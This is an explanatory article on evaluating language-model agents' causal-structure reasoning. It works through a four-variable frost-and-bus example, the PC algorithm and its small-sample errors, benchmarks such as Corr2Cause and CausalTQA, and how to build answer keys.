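# Testing whether language-model agents answer causal-structure questions correctly, and checking their answers against tool outputs

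## Causal-structure questions and the tools agents use to answer them

A causal-structure question asks which variables in a system cause which others. A doctor may want to know whether a drug lowers blood pressure directly or only through weight loss, and a biologist may want to know which proteins in a cell activate which others. Since about 1990, statisticians and computer scientists have worked on algorithms that answer such questions from data, a field called causal discovery. More recently, they have begun to give these algorithms to language-model agents as tools. An agent of this kind is a program in which a language model chooses a software tool, reads its output and writes an answer in ordinary language.

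A simple way to test such an agent is to give it statements, such as "A directly causes B", and have it label each one true, false or uncertain. "Uncertain" is the correct answer when the evidence fits some causal structures in which the statement is true and others in which it is false. This happens often, and a little theory with four variables is enough to show why.

### A graph with four variables

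A causal graph shows each variable as a point and has an arrow from every direct cause to its effect. Following the arrows must never lead back to the starting point, hence the technical name, directed acyclic graph or DAG. The example is

A → B → D ← C

Let A be overnight frost, B ice on the road, C roadworks and D a late bus. Frost directly causes ice, and ice and roadworks each directly cause the late bus. Frost is an *ancestor* of the late bus, since a chain of arrows leads from A to D, but it is not a direct cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out that a cause is direct only relative to the variables on the list. If "tyre grip" is added between ice and the late bus, ice is no longer a direct cause of D.

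A *common cause* is a variable with arrows to two others; this graph has none. A *common effect*, or *collider*, is a variable with arrows from two others, such as D. Colliders matter in what follows because they make it possible to infer the direction of an arrow from data.

Two variables are independent if learning the value of one leaves the probabilities for the other unchanged. They are conditionally independent given a third if the same holds among cases that share the third variable's value. The example graph implies:

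- A and C are independent.
- B and C are independent.
- A and D are independent given B.

Frost has no bearing on roadworks, and neither has ice. Frost and late buses do go together, but only through the ice, so among icy mornings it adds nothing to know whether there was frost. (A few more independences hold as well, such as A and C given B.)

The list follows from a general rule called *d-separation*, which applies to each path between two variables. A path is any route along the arrows, regardless of which way they point. Knowing the value of an ordinary variable in the middle of a path blocks that path. A collider instead blocks the path until its own value, or the value of a variable downstream of it, is known. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent.

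The path from B to C is blocked by default and knowing D opens it, so B and C are independent overall but dependent given D. For example, suppose ice and roadworks each occur on half of all mornings, independently, and the bus is late whenever at least one of them occurs. Over all mornings, the chance of roadworks is 1/2 whether or not there is ice. On late mornings it is 2/3, because roadworks occur in two of the three equally likely combinations that remain (ice alone, roadworks alone, both). If the bus is late and there was no ice, the chance of roadworks is 1. If the bus is late and there was ice, the chance is 1/2.

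### What observation leaves open

Reversing the arrow between A and B gives the graph A ← B → D ← C, in which B is a common cause of A and D. Every independence on the list still holds, because knowing a common cause blocks a path just as knowing the middle link of a chain does. Since P(A)P(B|A) = P(A,B) = P(B)P(A|B), either graph can generate any joint distribution that the other can. No amount of purely observational data, meaning data from watching the system without interfering, can therefore distinguish the two graphs.

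The other two arrows are different. With C → D reversed, the graph reads A → B → D → C, and ice would then affect roadworks, so B and C could not be independent. Reversing B → D also makes B and C dependent. The general criterion comes from Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*: two graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same links and the same colliders whose two causes have no link between them. (The literature also calls such a collider a v-structure.)

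All the graphs that imply the same independences form an *equivalence class*. The class here has two members. Its standard drawing, the completed partially directed acyclic graph or CPDAG, has an arrow where all members agree on the direction and a plain line where they do not:

A — B → D ← C

"B directly causes D" holds in both members, but "A directly causes B" holds in only one, so even a perfect analyst with unlimited observational data would have to call that claim uncertain.

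An *intervention* can settle the direction of causation. To intervene is to set a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes. On the graph, this removes the arrows that point into the variable. A crew that salts the road every night sets B to "no ice" whatever the weather. If frost (A) stays as common as before, B does not cause A, which leaves only A → B. One intervention is enough here. In general, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an experimenter who can set only one variable at a time may have to intervene separately on all but one of them, even when there are no hidden common causes.

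A language model can recall that ice does not cause frost without analyzing any data. Testers who want to measure inference from data therefore use variable names that don't reveal the answer. Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) shuffle the variable labels in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*. In *Causal Agent based on Large Language Model*, Han, Kuang and colleagues (2024) draw medical and marketing keywords at random, so the words in a question may have no causal relation to each other.

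### The PC algorithm

The PC algorithm is the tool that agents most need to understand. Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour introduced it in 1991, and its name comes from their first initials. It infers a completed partially directed acyclic graph (CPDAG) from independences. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) describes its two phases, finding the links and then directing them.

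On the example, PC starts with a line between every pair of variables, six in all. It tests each pair with nothing held fixed, finds that A and B are each independent of C, and deletes the lines A–C and B–C. For each deletion it records the *separating set*, the variables held fixed when the pair tested independent, which is empty for both pairs. The lines A–B, A–D, B–D and C–D remain. PC then repeats the tests with one neighbouring variable held fixed. It finds A and D independent given B, so it deletes A–D and records {B}. It deletes no other lines, and no variable has enough neighbours left for a larger conditioning set. The remaining lines form the *skeleton*, A–B–D–C.

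PC then looks at every run of three linked variables whose ends are not linked to each other. In B–D–C, the separating set of B and C is empty, so it does not contain D. If D were a link in a chain or a common cause, B and C would be dependent until D was held fixed. D must therefore be a collider, and PC draws B → D ← C. In A–B–D, the separating set of A and D contains B, so B is not a collider.

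Finally, PC applies Meek's rules, which direct any remaining line that can run only one way without creating a new collider or a loop. They change nothing on this graph, since A–B can run either way. They would matter if the late bus, D, were also linked to a missed appointment, E, which had no line to B or C. The arrow would have to run D → E, because E → D would create a collider that the tests had already excluded. For the original four variables, PC stops at A — B → D ← C, the correct CPDAG.

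It reaches that result only under certain assumptions. One is the causal Markov condition, under which a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything it does not affect. Every independence read off the graph above relies on this condition. The other assumptions are easier to violate.

- **No hidden common causes.** Suppose roadworks have no effect on the bus, but a burst water main causes both the roadworks and the delay, and nobody recorded it. C is still independent of A and B and still correlated with D, so PC draws the same C → D as before, wrongly. Relatives of PC such as FCI (Fast Causal Inference) allow for hidden causes and return a less definite graph.
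- **Faithfulness.** Every independence in the data must come from the structure and not from effects that happen to cancel. If frost also kept cars at home, and this sped up the bus by exactly as much as the ice slowed it, frost and lateness would be independent even though frost acts on the bus by two routes. Exact cancellation is a freak event. Near-cancellation is not, and in a modest sample it looks the same, which is why Deb and colleagues discard any test graph with a relevant partial correlation below 0.1.
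- **Reliable tests.** PC needs the right verdict from each test. Averin and colleagues consider this the most fragile assumption in practice, and it is the one that bears most on grading.

Each test returns a p-value, and *A practical guide to causal discovery with cohort data* (2021) describes the crude step that follows: below a chosen threshold PC concludes dependence, otherwise independence. A weak dependence in a small sample thus turns into an "independence". Treat the four variables as continuous measurements (degrees of frost, minutes of delay) with linear relations and normally distributed noise, and let the correlation be 0.4 between A and B and 0.4 between B and D. The correlation between A and D is then 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The usual test for such data, Fisher's z, computes

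√(n − k − 3) × |arctanh r|

where n is the number of observations, k the number of variables held fixed and r the sample correlation (after adjusting for those variables). At the 5% level a result above 1.96 counts as dependence. With 100 observations, and sample correlations equal to the true ones, the test gives 4.17 for A and B but only 1.59 for A and D. PC deletes A–D in the first round, with an empty separating set.

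The edge between A and D had to be removed anyway, so the skeleton is correct. But B is missing from the recorded separating set of A and D, so PC wrongly treats B as a collider and draws A → B ← D, which contradicts B → D ← C. If the software lets the later collider overwrite the earlier one, the result is either A → B → D ← C or A → B ← D ← C, depending on which collider it handles last. The first is the true graph, but PC reaches it by luck, and the data can't support the direction of the arrow from A to B. The second is wrong because it has late buses causing ice. About 150 observations would have been enough to avoid the mistake.

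This failure is realistic. *Interpretable confidence regions for causal discovery* (2026) lists colliders that require opposite directions for the same edge among the results of finite-sample error, along with outputs that are not a CPDAG, and its procedure discards such runs. Dependence on the order of the variables is also well documented. *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* (2012) reports that a modified version called PC-stable removes it from the skeleton but not from the colliders or the later orientations. When a test instead finds a dependence that does not exist, it leaves an extra edge in the graph. The tests get weaker as PC holds more variables fixed, so larger graphs are more prone to all of these problems.

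The right test also depends on the data. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) matches partial-correlation tests such as Fisher's z to jointly normal data, contingency-table tests to categorical data, and kernel methods to continuous data with nonlinear relations. An agent that picks the wrong test can get a wrong graph even if the program runs without errors.

### The agent loop

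Most tool-using agents follow a pattern from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). The model writes a *thought*, which is reasoning in ordinary language, and then takes an *action*, usually a tool call. The tool's reply is added to the text the model reads before its next step, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. Unlike a tool call, a thought changes nothing outside the model and brings back no new information. Agent frameworks call the reply an "observation", which can be confused with observational data, so *tool output* is the safer term.

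Causal agents differ mainly in what their tools return. In *CausalAgent* (Zhu, Chen and Cai, 2026), the model runs the PC algorithm on a separate tool server and gets back a list of variables and a matrix of the links between them. Han and colleagues' agent gets only a message that the graph now exists under a certain name, and must call further tools to ask about particular variables. Deb and colleagues allow one call per turn, which may be a statistical test, an intervention or the submission of a finished graph.

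Here is an invented log for the bus example, assuming a sample large enough for PC to succeed. The statement to label is "A directly causes B".

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Thought | The statement is about direction, so a correlation will not do. Run PC on all four variables. |
| Tool call | `run_pc {"filename": "bus.csv", "variables": ["A","B","C","D"], "alpha": 0.05}` |
| Tool output | `A -- B, B -> D, C -> D` |
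| Thought | The line between A and B has no arrow. Both directions fit the data. |
| Final answer | Uncertain |

### Right about the world, the data or the output

A causes B in the world that produced the data, so the statement is true. But given observational data alone, "uncertain" is the most defensible label, and it also follows from the tool's output.

The standards diverge further when PC makes an error. For example, the run with 100 observations ended in A → B ← D ← C. The statement "B directly causes D" is true of the world, and the equivalence class supports it, but the tool output reverses the arrow. An agent that answers "false" has read the tool output correctly but is wrong about the world. If it answers "true", the label is right, but nothing in its log supports it. The agent may have reasoned that late buses do not freeze roads, or it may have ignored the output.

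Published benchmarks use different answer keys. Deb and colleagues compare the submitted arrows with the hidden true graph, and also report a separate score against its CPDAG. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) counts a causal claim as valid only if it holds in every graph of the equivalence class. Han and colleagues define a direct cause as an arrow in the graph that PC returns. The same log can therefore get different marks under these three keys, so the grader has to decide which one the test is meant to use.

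## Choosing a test: stated facts, or data with tools

There are two ways to test whether an agent can work out the bus graph. The tester can state the independences in words (frost is independent of roadworks, frost is independent of lateness given ice, and so on) and ask whether frost directly causes ice. Or the tester can give the agent a table of data from several hundred mornings, with an independence test and the PC algorithm as tools, and ask the same question.

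If the question states the facts, the agent doesn't have to do any statistics. Every fact is true and none is missing, so an agent that answers wrongly has either misread the facts or reasoned badly from them. But this format doesn't test whether the agent would have chosen a suitable statistical test, passed it the right columns, or noticed that PC had returned an impossible result. Giving the agent a data table and tools tests all of these, but wrong answers are then harder to explain, and a right answer may be due more to the tool than to the agent.

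### Corr2Cause

The best-known test with stated facts is Corr2Cause, which Jin and colleagues built in 2023. They generated every distinct causal graph with two to six variables, 6,325 in all, counting graphs that differ only in their variable names as one. A program applied d-separation to each graph and sorted the graphs into 2,376 equivalence classes. For each class, it then wrote a description in English that first says the variables form a closed system, which rules out hidden causes, and then lists the correlations and independences.

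Each text comes with a hypothesis about two of the variables. Each pair has six possible hypotheses: direct causation in either direction, indirect causation in either direction, a common cause, or a common effect. The model must label the hypothesis "valid" if it holds in every graph of the class and "invalid" otherwise. This yields 207,972 items, about 95% of them with six variables, though the test set has a more even mix of sizes.

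The bus graph would contribute 36 hypotheses, six for each of its six pairs. Only three are valid: B directly causes D, C directly causes D, and B and C have a common effect. Four more, such as "A directly causes B", are true in only one of the two graphs in the equivalence class. The remaining 29 are false in both. Corr2Cause labels all 33 "invalid", so a model's answer of "invalid" to "A directly causes B" doesn't show whether it recognized that the direction is open or concluded that ice causes frost.

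Because valid claims are so rare, accuracy is a poor measure. In the test set that Jin and colleagues used, a program that always answers "invalid" is right 84.77% of the time. They therefore report F1, which combines precision (the share of "valid" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of valid claims that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On a scale from 0 to 100, always answering "invalid" gives an F1 of 0, and their random guesser scored 20.38.

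None of the 17 models tested did well. The best, at 33.38, was BART MNLI, a small model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-4 came second with 29.08, less than three points ahead of GPT-3 Curie, which scored 26.43 by answering "valid" to every item. GPT-4's errors followed a crude pattern, as it rejected every claim of direct causation, including the valid ones, and accepted most claims of a common cause.

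These scores are now out of date, as the next few pages will show, but a second experiment from the same study remains more relevant. Jin and colleagues trained 17 models on the Corr2Cause training items, and the best of them, a version of RoBERTa-Large, reached an F1 of 94.74. They then changed the test items in ways that should not affect the answers. The best model's F1 fell to 67.87 when they renamed the variables from A, B, C to Z, Y, X, and to 55.45 when they reworded the hypotheses, for example from "directly causes" to "directly affects". GPT2-Large dropped even further under renaming, from 94.29 to 31.99. The models had evidently learned which phrases tend to go with which label. In the original items, for instance, "a cause for" occurs much more often in invalid hypotheses than in valid ones. Public items are therefore best reused alongside a copy with renamed variables and reworded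 hypotheses.

### Leading the model through the algorithm

Since PC solves these problems mechanically, one remedy is to have the model imitate it. *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues, 2024) splits each item into eight fixed questions, a method called PC-SubQ. The first seven follow the steps of PC, and four of those are about finding the colliders, which is the hardest part. The last is whether the hypothesis holds in the finished graph. Each question comes with worked examples. Only the answers carry over from one question to the next, not the reasoning behind them.

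PC-SubQ had the highest F1 of the prompting methods tested on each of five models. For Google's PaLM 2, the score rose from 0.30 to 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. Renaming the variables in the worked examples did not lower the score, and rewording the examples lowered it only slightly. The method is slow, at 16 model calls per item, and it does worse with five or six variables than with fewer. Accuracy was close to 100% for up to four variables, but the correct answer to every two-variable and four-variable item in the test set was "invalid", so always answering "invalid" would score 100% on those items.

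A tester can also see where an answer went wrong. Sgouritsa and colleagues give an example in which the model drew the correct graph and then mistook an undirected line for an arrow in the last step. But they scored only the final answers, so it is unclear how common such errors are.

*Structured Thinking Matters* (Sun, Nogueira and Silva, 2025) uses a lighter form of guidance. Qwen3-32B first records the stated correlations and independences as a graph in a fixed format, then uses the graph to answer. F1 rose from 32.71 to 48.26. Most of the gain was in recall, and more than 60% of the model's "yes" answers were still wrong. The model writes the graph in the form of a tool call, but no tool computes anything. The "output" is the model's own summary of the text, so a tester can't use it as independent evidence to check the answer.

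The biggest improvement came with reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, first with all the stages of PC in a single prompt, then with a separate prompt for each of four stages and a small program passing the results along. With four prompts, 90.91% of the claims o3-mini labeled valid were in fact valid, and it found 77.78% of all the valid claims.

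| Model | F1, single prompt | F1, guided in steps | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 29.1 | not tested | Jin and colleagues |
| PaLM 2 | 30 | 64 | Sgouritsa and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.7 | 48.3 | Sun and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.6 | 79.8 | Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar |
| o3-mini | 66.3 | 83.8 | Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar |

The single prompts differed between models. GPT-4 and Qwen3-32B got a bare yes-or-no question, PaLM 2 got worked examples, and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 got a prompt that listed the steps of the PC algorithm. Some of the difference between the rows is therefore due to the prompts rather than the models. All five models are well behind those of late 2026, so 83.8 is better read as a lower bound on what current models can do. It was fair to say in 2023 that language models were near random at inferring causation from correlation, but that is no longer true.

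CLadder, a companion to Corr2Cause, also states its facts in words. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024) describes it as a dataset of about 10,000 questions that test reasoning about causal effects. Each question starts from a known causal graph, so CLadder measures whether a model can use a causal structure, not whether it can find one.

### CausalTQA

CausalTQA, the benchmark that Han and colleagues built for their agent, provides evidence as a data table. They simulated tables with three to ten variables, in which each variable is a nonlinear function of its direct causes plus normally distributed noise. GPT-3.5 then wrote a medical or marketing story around each question. The benchmark has about 1,400 questions at four levels, from whether two variables are independent to how large an effect is. At the two lower levels, the agent must answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

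The agent also ran on GPT-3.5. Its tools came from the Python libraries causal-learn (independence tests and the PC algorithm) and EconML (effect estimation). For comparison, Han and colleagues had a language model write its own analysis code and run it once.

| Level | Question | Agent with tools (%) | Model writing code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable | Are two variables independent? | 95.1 | 36.8 |
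| Variable | The same, with one variable held fixed | 99.4 | 29.4 |
| Variable | The same, with several held fixed | 99.4 | 34.1 |
| Edge | Does one directly cause the other? | 89.5 | no score given |
| Edge | Do they have a common effect? | 97.4 | no score given |
| Edge | Do they have a common cause? | 94.6 | no score given |
| Graph | Draw the graph of all variables | 81.8 | 59.1 |
| Graph | Draw the graph of some variables | 91.6 | 32.5 |
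| Effect | How large is the average effect? | 98.1 | 35.0 |

The comparison somewhat favors the agent, which could take up to 15 steps while the code-writing model had one attempt. The tools also handle much of the reasoning. For a common-cause question, for example, a dedicated tool inspects the stored graph and returns the answer in plain language. The edge-level scores therefore mostly measure whether GPT-3.5 can pick the right tool and fill in its inputs.

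The averages hide how much accuracy depended on the correct answer. On common-cause questions, the agent scored 100% in the medical stories and 98.5% in the marketing ones when the correct answer was "no", but only 72.7% and 75.0% when it was "uncertain". On marketing questions with the answer "yes", it scored 60.0%. Its overall marketing score of 93.8% is possible only if at least about 80% of the marketing common-cause questions had the answer "no", so an agent that always said "no" would have scored at least about 80%.

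On direct-cause questions, the agent got every "uncertain" item right and did worst on medical items with the answer "yes" (72.7%), so its errors don't show a general problem with uncertainty. Some of these groups are probably tiny, since 72.7% matches 8 out of 11 and 60.0% matches 3 out of 5. Han and colleagues suggest that the agent may lean towards certain answers.

Most of the failures came from wrong arguments in a tool call. One question asked whether "Nephrology" and "General Surgery" were independent. The agent treated this as a question about conditional independence and held the other variables in the story fixed. On graph-level questions, it sometimes asked for a graph of only some of the variables when the question was about all of them. The agent failed three of the 160 effect questions, also because of wrong arguments.

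### Where CausalTQA's correct answers come from

Han and colleagues report no case in which the agent called PC correctly but PC returned the wrong graph. This is surprising because PC regularly makes such mistakes, so it matters what they compared the answers with. They do not say how they produced the correct labels, but the available evidence is enough to work it out.

The labels cannot come directly from the true graphs. Every relation in a true graph is either present or absent, so the correct answer would never be "uncertain". The labels must come from either the equivalence class of the true graph or the graph that PC returned when it ran on the table. PC's graph seems more likely, because Han and colleagues define direct causes, common causes and common effects on it.

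The scores also suggest that the labels are almost certainly what the tools return when called correctly, rather than the truth. PC assumes that there are no hidden common causes. To draw the graph of only some variables, it has to ignore the rest, and any of those could be a hidden common cause. If the labels reflected the truth, the agent should therefore have done worse on these questions than on complete graphs, but it scored 91.6% on them and 81.8% on complete graphs. Similarly, the independence tool uses Fisher's z, a test designed for linear relations, but the agent's answers matched the labels up to 99.4% of the time on tables full of nonlinear relations.

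CausalTQA is still a reasonable test of whether an agent can operate causal software. But the 89.5% score on direct causes does not measure how often the agent was right about what causes what, and a reader who sees only that figure could easily think it does.

Scores on CausalTQA are also close to the maximum, so it has little room left to measure improvement in tool operation. With the stronger model GLM-4-Plus in place of GPT-3.5, the agent scored 100% on direct causes and common effects and 99% on common causes in the marketing questions. The weaker ChatGLM-4-air scored 33% on common causes, so the benchmark did distinguish between models available at the time. On the causal part of QRData, an existing set of questions about real datasets, the agent with GLM-4-Plus scored 57.3%, compared with 68.8% for humans. QRData differs from CausalTQA in more than its labels, so the agent's lower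 score on QRData has several possible causes, but it suggests that near-perfect scores on CausalTQA carry over poorly to real data.

### When the model writes its own analysis

An agent may also get a table and a programming environment but no ready-made causal tools. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, measured how much the ability to run code helps. Their benchmark, CausalPitfalls, covers 15 challenges based on well-known traps, such as a drug that seems to help patients overall but harms both the young and the old. It has 75 questions and 75 simulated datasets, and each dataset has more than 500 rows. Every challenge has five levels of difficulty. The easiest question about the drug names the variable to adjust for, and the hardest gives no hints.

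In direct prompting, the model sees the raw data and answers directly. In code-assisted prompting, it first writes a program and answers from the results. GPT-4o marks the answers against a hidden list of criteria, and a model's score is the average percentage of the available points. To check the marking, three doctoral students in statistics graded 150 answers by hand, and their marks differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 11% of the maximum.

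| Model | All questions, direct | All questions, with code | Causal discovery, direct | Causal discovery, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 40.7 | 43.0 | 37.0 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 32.4 | 36.1 | 20.8 | 25.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.2 | 29.4 | 18.6 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 | 16.4 | 23.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 14.4 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 6.4 |

Code helped most of the stronger models overall but hurt some of the small ones, which often wrote programs that failed to run. One chance to fix the program brought these models back to about their direct-prompting level. The two causal-discovery columns matter most here because they cover the direction of cause and effect and the handling of uncertain structures. On these questions the best model, o4-mini, lost ten points when it used code. A plausible reason is that a sound causal discovery analysis is harder to write than a short program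 for comparing groups, though the scores alone can't confirm this. Code helped o4-mini on other questions, most of all the hardest ones, where its score rose from 17.8 to 32.8.

Du and colleagues also ran a small experiment that any tester could copy. They gave three models data on the health effects of a drink, changing only the drink's name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged "HealthPlus" beneficial and "UltraSugar" harmful regardless of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial every time, even in the two cases where the data showed harm. A tester who had tried only HealthPlus with favourable data would have marked all three models correct.

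*CauSciBench* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) is closer to actual research. According to its 2025 abstract, it combines expert-selected problems from published papers with synthetic scenarios. The model has to choose a method and the relevant variables, compute the effect and interpret the result. Acharya and colleagues tested seven frontier models on this whole sequence. *InterveneBench* (2026), another benchmark, criticises the 2025 version for supplying the data in advance and concentrating on calculation, so that the model never has to design a study. *CauSciBench* has a more basic limitation for causal-structure questions, because its main result is the size of an effect. A model can estimate how much A changes B without having to establish from the data that the causal direction is from A to B.

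Other benchmarks that use data or experiments include *CausalDS* (2026), for data-science agents; *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026), which grades research design separately from calculation; and *ACED-Bench* (2026), in which agents gather their own evidence.

### What speaks for each type of test

If the test uses stated facts, a program can easily produce as many new items as the tester wants, with fresh variable names, and work out every correct label exactly from the equivalence class. It can also label "uncertain" separately from "false", which Corr2Cause does not do. The tester will need to make the items harder by adding variables, because reasoning models were already doing well with up to six in 2025.

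However, the tester should switch the tools off. Sgouritsa and colleagues point out that a model could otherwise call a program that runs PC, and would only have to convert the stated facts into the program's input format. PC makes no mistakes when the facts are complete and correct, so an agent could get a perfect score without reasoning about causal structure or dealing with a noisy result.

Only data with tools can show how an agent handles noisy results, which are what it will get in real use. This is also the only format that produces a tool output to check the answer against. Its value depends on how much of the analysis the tools do. CausalTQA's tools return an answer for the pair of variables in question, which leaves the agent little to infer. CausalPitfalls provides no causal tools, so a low score may reflect poor programming. For causal-structure questions, it is probably best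 to provide a working PC tool that returns a graph, as in the log for the bus example, and have the agent interpret the graph.

A tester of tool-using agents can make data with tools the main test and give the agent the same graphs as stated facts for comparison. If the agent labels "A directly causes B" uncertain when it is told the independences but true when it is given the data table, it evidently understands that the direction is open, so the log of its tool calls is the place to look for the mistake. If it answers "true" both times, a better tool is unlikely to help.

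## Writing the answer key

As the bus example showed, the correct label for a statement can depend on what the tester compares it with, so the tester has to choose one of three answer keys before writing any labels.

The *hidden-graph key* comes straight from the true graph. Every statement is either true or false, and a match means that the agent was right about the world. The *data key* contains the labels that a perfect analyst would reach with an unlimited amount of the kind of evidence the agent received. A match means that the agent concluded as much as this evidence allows, and no more. The *tool key* contains the labels that follow from what the tools returned in one particular run, mistakes included, so a match means that the agent read its tools correctly. The tester can write the hidden-graph and data keys in advance but has to derive the tool key from the log. (The labels that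 Han and colleagues use in CausalTQA probably amount to a tool key.)

The hidden-graph key suits agents that can experiment until they find the true graph. When agents can only observe, the key marks them wrong both for mistakes and for things nobody could have known from the data. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has agents study simulated crystals and predict the resonance frequency of a crystal they cannot manipulate. When GPT-5.2-high had only past measurements of six variables, it predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time, but the arrows in its causal graph scored an F1 of 0.471 against the hidden graph. When it could also intervene, the F1 rose to 0.80. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents can predict well without recovering the mechanism. That may be so, but interventions also supply arrow directions that observation may leave open, and the 0.471 doesn't show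 how many of the errors were directions the agent could not have known.

The same problem occurs outside causal graphs. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) audits DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark in which agents work out the laws of simulated worlds. The audit used the benchmark's own simulator, without a language model, to check whether rival laws would give different results in the experiments available to the agent. In two worlds, the agent had to name a "fractional operator" rather than a power law to get top marks, but no available experiment could distinguish the two.

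### Deriving the data key

The data key takes three steps:

1. List every causal graph that fits the evidence. For purely observational data, this is the equivalence class of the true graph.
2. Check whether the statement holds in each graph.
3. Label it "true" if it holds in all of them, "false" if it holds in none, and "uncertain" otherwise.

*A Local Method for Identifying Causal Relations under Markov Equivalence* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) also sorts variables into definite causes, definite non-causes and possible causes. Corr2Cause's validity rule is the same, except that it merges "false" with "uncertain".

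The class of the bus graph has two members, which give these labels for six statements:

| Statement | A → B → D ← C | A ← B → D ← C | Hidden-graph key | Data key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1. A directly causes B | holds | fails | true | uncertain |
| S2. B directly causes D | holds | holds | true | true |
| S3. A directly causes D | fails | fails | false | false |
| S4. A is a direct or indirect cause of D | holds | fails | true | uncertain |
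| S5. B and C both directly cause D | holds | holds | true | true |
| S6. C is a direct or indirect cause of A | fails | fails | false | false |

S4 is the item a tester is most likely to get wrong. It doesn't mention ice (B), but frost (A) can delay the bus only through ice. If the arrow between A and B is reversed, frost causes nothing.

The tester also has to evaluate each statement as a whole rather than combine the labels of its parts. "A directly causes B" and "B directly causes A" are both uncertain, but "one of A and B directly causes the other" is true, and "each directly causes the other" is false.

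For single arrows, there is a shortcut. *Definite Non-Ancestral Relations and Structure Learning* (2021) notes that for every plain line in a CPDAG, the class contains a graph with each direction. A claim of direct causation along a plain line is therefore always uncertain. For indirect causes, the CPDAG is easy to misread. Fang and colleagues give an example about lung disease, in which smoking connects to dyspnoea (shortness of breath) by two routes:

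smoking — lung cancer → either disease → dyspnoea

smoking — bronchitis → dyspnoea

("Either disease" means lung cancer or tuberculosis.) The correct label for "Smoking is a direct or indirect cause of dyspnoea" is "true", even though both routes start with a plain line. Lung cancer and bronchitis have no line between them, so if both lines were arrows into smoking, smoking would be a collider, which the CPDAG rules out. In every member of the class, therefore, at least one arrow leaves smoking, and either arrow leads on to dyspnoea.

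### How interventions and background knowledge change the key

An intervention eliminates every graph on the list that predicted a different result. In the earlier example, salting the road left frost as common as before, which ruled out the graph in which ice causes frost. If the agent also has this evidence, S1 and S4 become "true", and the data key is identical to the hidden-graph key.

Cancelling all roadworks would not have changed the answer key, because both graphs predict the same result. The tester therefore needs to know which variable the experimenter set, not just that the agent had experimental data. *Jointly interventional and observational data* (2013) defines the equivalence class here as the graphs that remain indistinguishable given the interventions, and *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) gives a graphical criterion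 for deciding whether two graphs belong to the same class.

Background knowledge can remove graphs without an experiment, and one known arrow may settle others. For example, the class of the chain A — B — D, without C, has three members: A → B → D, A ← B ← D and A ← B → D. If the analyst knows that A causes B, only A → B → D is left, because an arrow from D to B would make B a collider. *Causal Inference and Causal Explanation with Background Knowledge* (2013) proves that Meek's rules, the four rules for drawing such conclusions, never direct a line wrongly.

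An agent that knows A is frost and B is ice can therefore reasonably call S1 true. The data key for S1 is fair only if the variables have neutral names or the instructions require the agent to ignore what it knows about them.

The way the tester simulates the data can also reveal the directions of arrows. Suppose A → B is linear and both variables have the same amount of random noise. B then varies more than A, because it has its own noise plus variation from A. If the arrow ran from B to A, A would vary more. An analyst who knew the noise was equal could settle S1 by comparing the two variances. *Learning Gaussian DAG Models without Condition Number Bounds* (2025) uses this kind of information. PC ignores it, so the paper counts PC as correct if it finds the right equivalence class. Deb and colleagues list one noise variance per difficulty level. If all variables in a graph share that variance,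 their observational data contain more information about direction than the CPDAG shows. In linear data with normally distributed noise, rescaling every column to the same variance removes this extra information. Nonlinear data can reveal directions in other ways, so the tester should state which assumptions the perfect analyst may make.

### When the sample is too small for the data key

The data key assumes unlimited data, but an agent might get 100 rows. As shown earlier, PC can then miss the weak dependence between frost and lateness and draw arrows that contradict each other. An analyst with such a sample could reasonably be cautious and treat S2 as an open question, but that answer would be scored as wrong under the data key.

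The tester can calculate how likely this is. With a true correlation of 0.16 between A and D, a Fisher's z test at the 5% level detects the dependence in only 36% of samples of 100. The 150 observations mentioned earlier are enough if the sample correlation equals the true one, but sample correlations vary, so the chance of detection is only 50%. It takes about 305 observations to reach 80% and about 500 to reach 95%.

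PC needs several correct test results at once, so it's better to check the whole procedure. The tester can draw a thousand datasets of the planned size from the hidden graph, run PC on each, and count how often it returns A — B → D ← C. If it often fails, the sample is too small. But however large the sample, a test at the 5% level will find a dependence between two independent variables one time in twenty, so the threshold should become stricter as the sample grows.

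Some graphs need an impractical amount of data. According to *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012), PC is "pointwise but not uniformly consistent". For any one faithful graph with given effect strengths, it is almost certain to be right once the sample is large enough, but no sample size is large enough for all of them, since a dependence can be arbitrarily weak. The usual remedy is *strong faithfulness*, which requires every partial correlation that isn't zero to exceed some minimum. For n observations and p variables, *Algebraic Statistics in Practice* (2019) gives a minimum that scales as

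√(log p / n)

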